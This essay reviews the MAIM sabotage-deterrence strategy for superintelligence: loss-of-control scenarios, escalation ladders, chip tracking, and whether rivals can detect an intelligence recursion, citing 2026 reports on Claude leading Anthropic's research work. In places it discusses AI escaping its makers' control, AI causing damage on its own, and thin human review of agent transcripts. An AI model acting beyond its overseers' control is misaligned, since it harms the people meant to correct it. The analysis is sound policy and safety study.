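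| Erosion of control | Competitiveness |
| Shifting basis of economic power | Competitiveness |

"Superintelligence Strategy" assigns a different tool to each of the three kinds of loss of control. This makes sense because sabotage works best against a large project. A state that attempts a recursion needs such a project, and a rival can threaten to disable it. Someone who unleashes an agent may need only a copy of a model and some rented chips, so the remedy is to keep them from getting the model. Erosion of control involves no project to disable. It comes from millions of ordinary decisions to use AI, and the state making the threat would be making the same decisions at home.

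Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM "curtails many loss of control scenarios". Judging by the chart, they seem to mean scenarios that begin with a state racing to build superintelligence. They are not entirely consistent about this, since an appendix puts ways of measuring a recursion under nonproliferation. But such measurements are useful for both deterrence and nonproliferation, so their placement probably doesn't reflect a different view of what sabotage is for.

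Hendrycks and colleagues address erosion of control under the heading of competitiveness, which is odd because competition causes it. They recommend adopting AI weapons and carefully integrating AI into military command, which would hand more decisions to AI. They also recommend laws to constrain AI agents and measures to help governments make better decisions. Those could slow the erosion, but a country that adopted the weapons faster than the laws would make it worse.

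Some readers have taken MAIM to cover much more than the chart does. Mazarr writes that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it as a way to control AI development and so mitigate all three dangers, including terrorism. He knows the strategy has two other tools but calls MAIM its "linchpin". In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney reads MAIM more narrowly, as the argument that great powers will use force to stop a rival from developing superintelligence unilaterally.

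Delaney's reading fits the chart better. It also matches *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, in which the Center for AI Safety, directed by Hendrycks, summarised the paper when it came out. The newsletter says that deterrence may constrain states but that security also requires keeping AI capabilities from terrorists. Sabotage might also delay misuse by slowing AI down, as Mazarr could argue, but probably not by enough. Hendrycks expects dangerous abilities to arrive at different times, and an AI could become an expert virologist well before anyone attempts a recursion, so a state that waited for a recursion before acting would be too late to prevent that.

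Mazarr thinks the likelier danger is a growing series of separate harms, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI that causes damage by itself, and that attacks on data centres cannot fix these. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with him about the pathogen and the terrorist cyberattack, which is why they propose nonproliferation. On the narrower reading of MAIM, the disagreement is about the two dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to deterrence. Mazarr thinks a sudden bid for dominance is unlikely enough that threats of sabotage would do more harm than good, and he would rely on restraint and resilience instead.

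Even for a recursion, MAIM's aim is narrower than a permanent ban. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if humanity chooses to attempt one, it should do so with extensive preparation and oversight, and without "extreme competitive pressure". In the interview, Hendrycks said that states might accept a project that shared its benefits or that several countries ran together. So MAIM is supposed to prevent one country from starting a recursion alone and in a hurry. It would leave open whether anyone should ever start one, and who would decide.

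### Why they rejected the alternatives

Hendrycks and colleagues present their approach as a replacement for three others. The first is to leave AI developers alone. Its supporters oppose export controls on chips and mandatory tests for dangerous abilities, and want companies to keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They say restrictions would slow American companies and help China, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

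Hendrycks and colleagues reject the hands-off approach mainly because they think attackers have the advantage over defenders. If that is true in biology, selling chips and releasing models to everybody will eventually arm a terrorist. Hendrycks also thinks precautions would hinder innovation only slightly. He said in the interview that testing a chatbot for malicious uses takes about a week, though he expected the trade-off to become harder once companies sell agents that act for their customers. Under the hands-off approach, a state whose rival starts a recursion can also only hope that its own companies get there first.

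The second alternative is a moratorium. Some supporters want to stop AI development now, and others want to stop when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armed forces want hacking abilities, so a test that finds them could make a government more eager to continue. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue too. Hendrycks does not expect companies to stop voluntarily either, because he thinks competition determines most of what they do. He would rather states shift their rivalry to areas such as robotics, drones and chips, where getting ahead is less likely to upset the balance of power.

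These are good objections to a voluntary moratorium, though they are weaker against Yudkowsky's version, which was backed by airstrikes. But his alliance would have to give up its own large training runs first, whereas under MAIM a state can make the threat while its own companies continue training. That makes MAIM easier to start, but it also makes the threat look more self-serving to the country receiving it.

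Hendrycks and Khoja later described deterrence as a route to agreements of this kind. They argue that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations, and that a standoff gives states a reason to build the means to do both. On this view, a moratorium would fail as a first step, but something like it could come later.

The third alternative is a monopoly, in which one project gets far ahead and stays there. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international version, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, but say it has attracted less interest from policymakers. They mainly argue against the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended to Congress. They picture it as a desert compound full of chips and leading researchers, with the declared goal of building superintelligence before China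 does.

The original Manhattan Project was secret, and Hendrycks doubts that a modern one could be. The data centre would be visible to satellites, and people would notice if several hundred well-known researchers disappeared. Many of the researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals or have family in rival countries. The project would lose much of its talent if it excluded them, but Beijing could put pressure on them if they took part. Hendrycks and Schmidt noted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the original project, despite its secrecy, gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for only about four years.

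China would therefore know about the project in time to stop it, and would have reason to stop it whether it expected the Americans to keep control of their superintelligence or lose it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would sabotage the project before it finished, and that pursuing it would leave the United States less secure.

That conclusion is a prediction about Chinese leaders, and Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was not claiming they already thought this way. A moderator of the Alignment Forum, where he posted his commentary, complained that the paper kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable. The complaint matters most for the monopoly strategy, because if Beijing underestimated the project or decided that an attack was too dangerous, the Americans might finish it, and the remaining argument against it would be the risk of losing control.

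## March 2025: how sabotage threats and chip controls are meant to work

For MAIM to stop a race to superintelligence without an attack, rivals must notice a project to build it and judge that the project could upset the balance of power or escape its makers' control. The builders must then expect a rival to disable the project before they finish. Since an unfinished superintelligence is worth little, the builders hold back or choose a slower, less alarming way of working.

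A rival doesn't have to be close to superintelligence to make the threat, because disrupting a huge project costs far less than building one. Writing in TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt imagined Beijing on the verge of success and the United States threatening cyberattacks on its data centres. They expected Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond similarly to an American lead, even though Putin has little chance of getting there first. Hendrycks and colleagues think one capable rival that finds the risk unacceptable is enough to create the threat, so the builders would have to reassure every capable rival.

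Under MAIM, a state acts before a rival's project succeeds, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack. A state making the MAIM threat therefore has to act in time, but it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja call such action preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, though by the usual distinction both look more like prevention.

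*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper from MIRI, uses the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Its rivals must be able to detect the attempt and respond faster than that. If the breakout time is six months, and the rivals would take three months to notice and two to decide and act, they would stop the project with a month to spare. If better algorithms cut the breakout time to four months, the rivals would be a month too late, and a government that knew this would have little reason to hold back.

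Stability therefore depends on how much rivals can see, how well they can sabotage, and how long a breakout takes. States can change all three. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could allow each other more monitoring, or lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

Each step also depends on what states believe. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, they will slow down only if they see a substantial risk that someone will sabotage their project or that pressing on will lead to military escalation. Critics dispute whether governments would believe the risk is that high, and whether rivals could recognize a forbidden project in time.

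### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues use "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project. They arrange the possible responses to a dangerous project in an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

- espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where;
- covert sabotage, which spoils the work while leaving its owner unsure whether anyone interfered;
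- overt cyberattacks, which visibly disrupt the work;
- physical strikes on data centres and other facilities;
- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Espionage does no damage, but a state needs it to know whether to go further. The last rung of the ladder moves from denial to punishment and could start a war over far more than AI. Hendrycks prefers the lower rungs. In the Lawfare interview, he called physical strikes "pretty needless" because cyberattacks could achieve the same result with less risk of escalation, and he said the United States should improve its ability to spy on foreign projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks.

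Hendrycks and Khoja think the ladder would be useful even against a government determined to press ahead. Small early responses would show it that rivals are alarmed and willing to go further, and it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept fortifying its project and refused to talk, other states would have good evidence of its intentions before deciding on drastic action. They could also reserve their most serious threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion. That might push the government towards safer methods, which is a more attainable aim than preventing superintelligence.

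Covert sabotage is hard to reconcile with a system of announced threats. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the general risk of sabotage is enough to deter a builder, even if no one knows who was responsible. That seems right only if the builder suspects sabotage, and it may blame faulty equipment instead, as happened with Stuxnet.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. The original summary, which Hendrycks reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, was less clear. It said that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while a later version says that they may threaten to do so. The correction matters because deterrence has already failed if a state has to carry out its threat.

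### Is this already the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation. They argue that it is the default because AI projects are already easy to spy on and sabotage. On this view, states don't need a treaty and only have to recognize the situation they are in.

The argument depends largely on how hard it is to protect a large data centre. One built above ground has no reliable defence against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, adding several years, and that the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling so many chips would be a serious engineering problem. A rival could still recruit the staff, hack the computers, or interfere before the builders finished digging. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI labs is lax,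 and that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI chips for months or years. A project that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

Events in 2026 supported the claim about buildings. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Iran and the United States attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region during the war. Iran hit one Amazon site in Bahrain twice. Philip Wray, an insurance executive, described data centres as giant warehouses with very expensive equipment inside, and said their owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Amazon still had no timeline for recovery six months after Iranian drone strikes.

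Destroying a data centre does not necessarily stop a project, though. Goldman notes that cloud companies build in redundancy, so customers can usually get their data and computing power from another site when one fails. One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* doubted that cyberattacks could disable anything for more than days or weeks, and pointed to the dozens of large data centre campuses belonging to different companies. A recursion that could run on a small share of a country's best chips might survive the loss of several sites, while one that needed most of them would have few places to move to. The Gulf attacks may also encourage states to build data centres underground, which the United Arab Emirates was considering despite the cost, according to Tom's Hardware.

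The default claim also depends on what governments think, and the evidence on that in 2025 was thin. Hendrycks did not claim that Chinese leaders already thought this way, and in TIME he and Schmidt said only that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter relayed a question from the writer Robert Wright, who asked why, if AI was advancing as fast as forecasters said, a rational adversary of the United States would not already have started sabotaging American AI projects. The reader wondered whether adversaries were holding off because they expected to gain more from spying.

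The means of sabotage existed in 2025, but there was little sign that governments thought they were in a standoff. "Default" is best read as a forecast of how frightened and capable states would behave once they took superintelligence seriously. Until then, a government could start a project without expecting anyone to stop it, so the threat of sabotage would not affect its decision.

### Keeping the standoff stable

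Even if a standoff arises by itself, it could collapse into war. The superpowers had to maintain theirs deliberately, most famously by giving up national missile defences in the ABM Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to ensure that each side can still stop the other's AI project and to keep any attack from escalating.

States would begin by explaining their escalation ladders to one another. A government that knows a cyberattack on its training run is a response to that run is less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a general war. Barnett and Scher suggest that a good ladder would avoid large jumps in severity and give both sides clear ways to de-escalate. They also ask which emergency communication channels states would need.

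Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres far from cities. This follows the Cold War principle of "city avoidance", under which the superpowers aimed at each other's military bases instead of their populations. The same reasoning applies to electricity, since disrupting a data centre's power plant would do much more harm if the plant also served a city, as Hendrycks pointed out in the Lawfare interview. Remote siting makes an attack less deadly. It presumably also makes an attack easier to order, which makes the threat more credible but increases the risk to people working at the data centre.

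States would also agree not to fortify their data centres. Like missile defence in the nuclear standoff, fortification could convince a government that it was safe to go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that even a rumour of a hardened project could frighten a rival into acting early. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

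Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Most data centres run software such as chatbots and business applications, and a state relying on spies alone might attack the wrong building, or all of them. The threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to seek inspections, because a government that refuses them remains under suspicion and therefore at risk of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members could fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory.

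An inspector who can see enough to detect a recursion can probably also see valuable secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI as the inspector. It would examine the code on site and send out only a verdict, perhaps a single bit indicating whether the project complies. The operators could then erase the AI, whereas human inspectors would remember what they had seen. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, and both governments would need a way to confirm that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

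The most cooperative measure is a joint off-switch, which would let states halt a project without attacking it. It would replace sabotage with an agreed mechanism, much as inspections replace espionage. Barnett and Scher are looking for coordinated ways to establish sabotage capabilities, and ask what the "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres would be.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the minimal form to lead to the others. But fear of sabotage might instead make governments more secretive, as it would AI labs in Critch's account, and they might then never make the first move towards openness.

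### Denying capability to terrorists

The threat of sabotage is meant to influence what China and the United States intend to do with their AI capabilities. Both countries have researchers, chips and money, and neither could take these from the other without something close to war. Deterrence works only on a government that wants to survive and can weigh risks. Terrorists may not want to survive or be able to weigh risks, so states have to keep them from getting these capabilities.

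The two tools also depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM needs nonproliferation because a clear escalation ladder has little deterrent value if an extremist group or a reckless regime has a large stock of AI chips.

A group that wants an AI to guide it through making a pathogen could obtain chips and develop a model, steal a finished model from a leading company, or open an account with that company and ask. Hendrycks and colleagues propose compute security to counter the first route, information security to counter the second, and AI security to counter the third.

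Compute security means knowing where the most powerful AI chips are and keeping smugglers from moving them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* proposes that governments keep detailed records of who owns each chip, enforce export controls with larger penalties, and verify that owners have taken obsolete chips out of service. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites around the clock. Manufacturers would add security features to the chips, in some cases just by updating their built-in software. One feature is geolocation, which lets a chip's location be checked against the records.

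Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME that governments should treat AI chips more like uranium. Hendrycks thinks rivals would go along with this because each benefits when the other keeps good track of dangerous material. The United States, for example, wants Russia to know where its uranium and plutonium are. He distinguishes tracking chips from denying them to powerful states, which he considers worth thinking about but not the main purpose of the proposal. China may doubt the distinction when the United States uses export controls for both.

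Chip controls do much less against a group that already has a finished model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Information security is meant to keep groups from getting one by protecting the model's weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which a thief could copy onto a drive. Hendrycks wants companies to be able to resist terrorists, criminals and their own disloyal employees, which is security level 3 or 4 on the scale he uses. He considers level 5, which would keep out the most capable governments, much less important.

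He stops short of level 5 for two reasons. In the Lawfare interview, he said it would take many years and hurt competitiveness, since companies would lose many of their researchers. He also thought it would make the standoff less stable, because rivals who cannot see into a project will fear the worst.

Barnett and Scher also say that security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states observe projects and interfere with them, though they leave open whether projects will meet this requirement. It is hard to achieve because a company would have to leave itself open to the world's best hackers while keeping out anyone who might learn from them or buy their tools. A foreign government that stole the weights would also have to guard its copy, and the company would have no control over how well it did so.

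AI security covers the remaining route, in which the group uses the model as a customer. Developers would add safeguards that detect and refuse dangerous requests. Hendrycks compares this to the way DNA synthesis companies screen orders for the sequences of known pathogens. The safeguards work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers and can see what customers are asking. With an open-weight model, users can try to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Barnett and Scher's list of unsolved problems includes whether developers can train a highly capable model that remains safe after its weights are released.

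### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will prevent destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify more reliably. *Against racing to AGI* argues that chips and algorithms will keep improving, so a deterrence regime is likely to be temporary, and that escalation becomes quite plausible if rivals have not reduced the threats they pose to each other. The delay would still be valuable because it would give researchers more time to work out how to control very advanced systems.

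Hendrycks and colleagues end their paper with what they hope will follow. Countries would grow richer from the AI that the standoff permits. Trade would give their leaders more to lose from conflict, and relations between the great powers would ease. States could then begin an intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision. They would proceed slowly, with a low tolerance for risk, and negotiate how to share the benefits. Hendrycks said in the Lawfare interview that any such arrangement would come "much later on".

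The standoff is meant to postpone superintelligence, not ban it permanently. It restrains states through fear of one another, but the hoped-for ending requires that fear to fade. Barnett and Scher point out that if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek dominance over each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Supervision would therefore have to be working before states withdrew their threats. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium in a world of sabotage threats, and the risk of war as high. They would use the same monitoring and off-switches to prepare for a worldwide halt, which could last for decades, until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without catastrophe.

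## 2025: can rivals define and detect a forbidden project?

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues left fairly open which projects would provoke sabotage and how rivals would detect them. Much of the criticism that followed concerned these two points.

### Seven conditions

In April 2025 David Abecassis of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, compared MAIM with the general theory of deterrence. His essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), lists seven conditions for a threat to work:

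1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Others believe it is able to carry out the threat.
5. Others believe it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side could gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the theory with Taiwan. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, and the implied red line is the start of a large-scale attack. Washington keeps its response vague, but it would need little or no espionage to learn that an invasion had begun.

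The last four conditions concern the threat and the state receiving it. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, or that delay alone would deter a state with so much to gain. The first three concern the red line, and he thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a good one.

### A line at full automation

Hendrycks and colleagues do not precisely define the term "destabilizing AI projects." The clearest candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks said that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

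Abecassis replies that labs approach full automation gradually. Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for an aggressor's tactic of taking many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A lab's AI might first write code to its researchers' instructions, then run the experiments, and later propose which experiments to run while a researcher approves the list. A rival that accepted the first step has no obvious reason to attack over the second. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and contrast AI development with nuclear deterrence. The established nuclear powers tolerate one another's arsenals, but none of them would mistake a launch for normal activity.

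Abecassis also argues that a state that waits for full automation before it responds has waited about as long as it can. AI that writes software by itself would be permitted, but its owner could switch it to AI research. If the research went quickly, the owner might soon have a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would have to notice the switch and respond before then.

Rivals could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that make recursion possible. But training a model to program well is likely to make it better at AI research too, whether or not anyone intends it, so the line would have to cover a great deal of ordinary development. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They also keep finding ways to improve models after training, for example by giving them better tools, so a model that was below the line in March might be over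 it in June. A foreign government would face all these difficulties and would have to monitor the work from abroad.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that a recursion is a usable line, because disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation by itself. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. If that line proves too late, states could use the inspections that MAIM encourages to enforce earlier ones.

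Their more ambitious reply is that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. Nobody has specified exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. Laws also work with loose terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague a threshold for anyone to know what to expect. But they think governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks, and that if talks failed, the builder would learn from a mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

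These comparisons only partly work. With the power grid, the uncertainty is over how much damage would be too much, and everyone would know the power was out. With a recursion, a rival may not know whether anything has happened. The law can use words like "reasonable" because a court decides what they mean in each case, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey. Vagueness could still keep a cautious government well back from the line, but a government that believes it is far behind might read it as permission.

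A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that the gap between a state's AI and its rival's endangers the state more than how capable either AI is. This is a reason to single out a recursion, which could widen the gap quickly, but it also makes the line harder to communicate. Whether a project creates a dangerous gap depends on what the other side has in secret, so a builder could cross the line without knowing.

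### Threats to win inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state has to know that a forbidden project exists before it can threaten to sabotage it, and it may need inspections to find out.

Abecassis sees only one solution, which is for the state to threaten things it cannot link to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival becomes more transparent. He calls this apparently unprecedented and points out that states have reason to resist blackmail. Anything they disclosed under such pressure would need very careful checking.

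Hendrycks and Khoja see the same connection between threats and inspections as a strength, because a standoff would give governments a reason to build verification systems they would otherwise put off.

The problem is less circular than Abecassis suggests, because a state needs only enough suspicion to make its request for an inspection believable, not proof of a recursion, and ordinary espionage can provide that. The greater danger is that rivals could misread a refusal. A government may turn inspectors away to protect trade secrets or to hide how far behind it is. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government treated Iraq's incomplete cooperation with inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, but the invaders found no stockpiles.

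### DeepSeek and the limits of counting chips

Even a clear definition of a forbidden project is of little use if rivals cannot detect one. Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM could work if states could observe each other well enough, but in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) he gives four reasons to doubt that they can.

His first concerns what rivals would observe. Outsiders can most easily count chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations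 said they were surprised.

DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that intelligence agencies can miss an advance in algorithms, but weaker evidence that they would miss a recursion. DeepSeek was catching up with American companies, and it revealed its advance itself by publishing the model. In a recursion, thousands of AI systems doing research day and night would need a lot of chips to run and to do their experiments, which would give rivals more to detect. But every gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips a recursion would need, and a rival might not know how far that number had fallen.

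Arnold's second reason is that he expects progress to come in spurts, possibly too fast for spies to follow. A government that saw signs of a rival nearing a breakthrough could wait for better information or attack at once. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, which would give it a reason to strike first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contributors disagree about whether a faster race makes this worse. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

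Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many places. He counts at least a dozen American labs developing leading models, some at several sites, with more in Europe. China can probably detect a rival's project more easily than the United States can, since security at American labs is lax, while Chinese labs work closely with a state that can watch its citizens with few restrictions. American analysts can at least study the models that Chinese companies release openly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development needs less centralization, but Arnold warns that such inspectors might not exist until it is too late. The commenter defending MAIM thought states might agree, for the sake of stability, to keep their computing power centralized even after they no longer had to.

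Finally, spying on rival projects could cause a crisis. A spy who can tell how far a project has got can probably steal some of it. Both sides would therefore tighten security, and might spread false information to appear further behind than they were. The same commenter saw theft more favourably, as a mild form of sabotage that narrows the gap between rivals. That could calm the thief, but the victim would have lost its lead, and there would be two copies of a dangerous model to guard.

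Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely. But they argue that this doesn't count against MAIM, because any race to superintelligence would have the same problems, and MAIM at least includes proposals to reduce them through inspections and agreed responses. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers an unrestrained race, but not to Abecassis, who wants the standoff to be over something easier to see.

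### What a warning is worth

A state watching a rival can raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In his example of a missed advance, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese lab has adopted a powerful new model design.

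False alarms can outnumber real warnings even when the intelligence is good. In an invented example, rivals assess 1,000 large AI projects over some years, and 2% of them are recursions. Intelligence agencies correctly flag 90% of the recursions and wrongly flag 5% of the other projects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other projects | 49 | 931 | 980 |
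| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged projects, about 27%, are recursions. Harmless projects are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms, so a state that attacked every flagged project would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

Better detection would hardly help, since even if the agencies caught all 20 recursions, the share of flagged projects that were real would rise only to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 79%. An independent second check on the flagged projects, with the same error rates as the first, would raise it to about 87%, though it would also mistakenly clear about two real recursions. An inspection might serve as such a check, but only if it did not rely on the same evidence and was not fooled by the same deception.

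A frightened government might attack anyway. With these figures, attacking every flagged project would hit 49 harmless ones to stop 18 recursions. That looks worthwhile to a government that thinks missing a recursion is at least 2.7 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, and one that expects a recursion to end in its own subjugation would think it much worse than that. But this comparison leaves out milder responses. A 27% chance of a recursion is a good reason to ask for an explanation or an inspection but a poor reason to launch missiles. The escalation ladder is therefore probably MAIM's best protection against false alarms, though it works only if the state has time to try the milder steps first.

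### What Anthropic's research looked like in 2026

In 2025 both sides were arguing about a recursion that nobody had come close to attempting. In September 2026 Anthropic, the leading American lab that makes the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and promised to publish such measurements regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

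*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sorted about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no use of AI to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

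Anthropic had therefore not begun a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said the same in June, defining recursive self-improvement as AI building its own successor fully autonomously and adding, "We are not there yet." This is some support for Hendrycks and Khoja, because drawing the line at full autonomy made it clear that Anthropic had not crossed it. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also happened as Abecassis described, through many small changes in how people worked, with no single event that a foreign government could have called a violation.

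The top two levels may also be hard to tell apart, because a company can keep someone nominally in charge of work they no longer follow. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and people review about 50 of those. Researchers presumably also supervise their own agents, so these reviews are not the only human oversight. But a government could truthfully deny running a fully autonomous project even if its researchers approved nearly everything their AIs proposed.

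AI was already speeding up research before it reached full autonomy. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

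If the central estimate is right, Abecassis's first condition is in some doubt. A company working at twice the old pace for a year would gain a year on an equal rival that had not sped up, without crossing a line set at full autonomy. That gain is far smaller than the nine years in the earlier example of a tenfold speedup, but it may still alarm a rival that thinks it is only months behind.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in the research labour behind it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats AI progress as the product of computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she uses a range of two to three times. Finding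 better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that these count equally and that the output depends on the square root of each. Improving methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. The assumptions are crude, though Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. A rival that could measure only the improvement in finished models would see the pace double and might not realize how much of the work AI was already doing.

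A rival that sees only public models might miss an acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, rivals could no longer judge their progress by their products.

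Rivals would still have other clues. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which revealed something about what the company had. Mills's sources talked to a journalist, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably find people who would talk too. AP (2026) reported METR's finding on the day it came out. American labs in 2026 were poor at keeping the general state of their research secret, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that rivals can watch them. But MAIM requires each side to be able to watch the other, and nothing comparable was available about Chinese labs.

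### What an inspector could establish

METR's assessment is also the closest thing so far to a test of the inspections that MAIM would need. Anthropic invited METR in, shared private data and let it interview about 15 employees, but did not give it unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, in which an inspector releases only a verdict. Beijing would have little reason to trust METR's account of evidence it cannot see, though an American reader may be willing to.

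The evidence METR saw didn't settle the question either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. They also disagreed about thresholds that Anthropic had written. One is for progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI, which means that the pace has roughly doubled and that automated research is plausibly the cause. Cotra quotes Anthropic's statement in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

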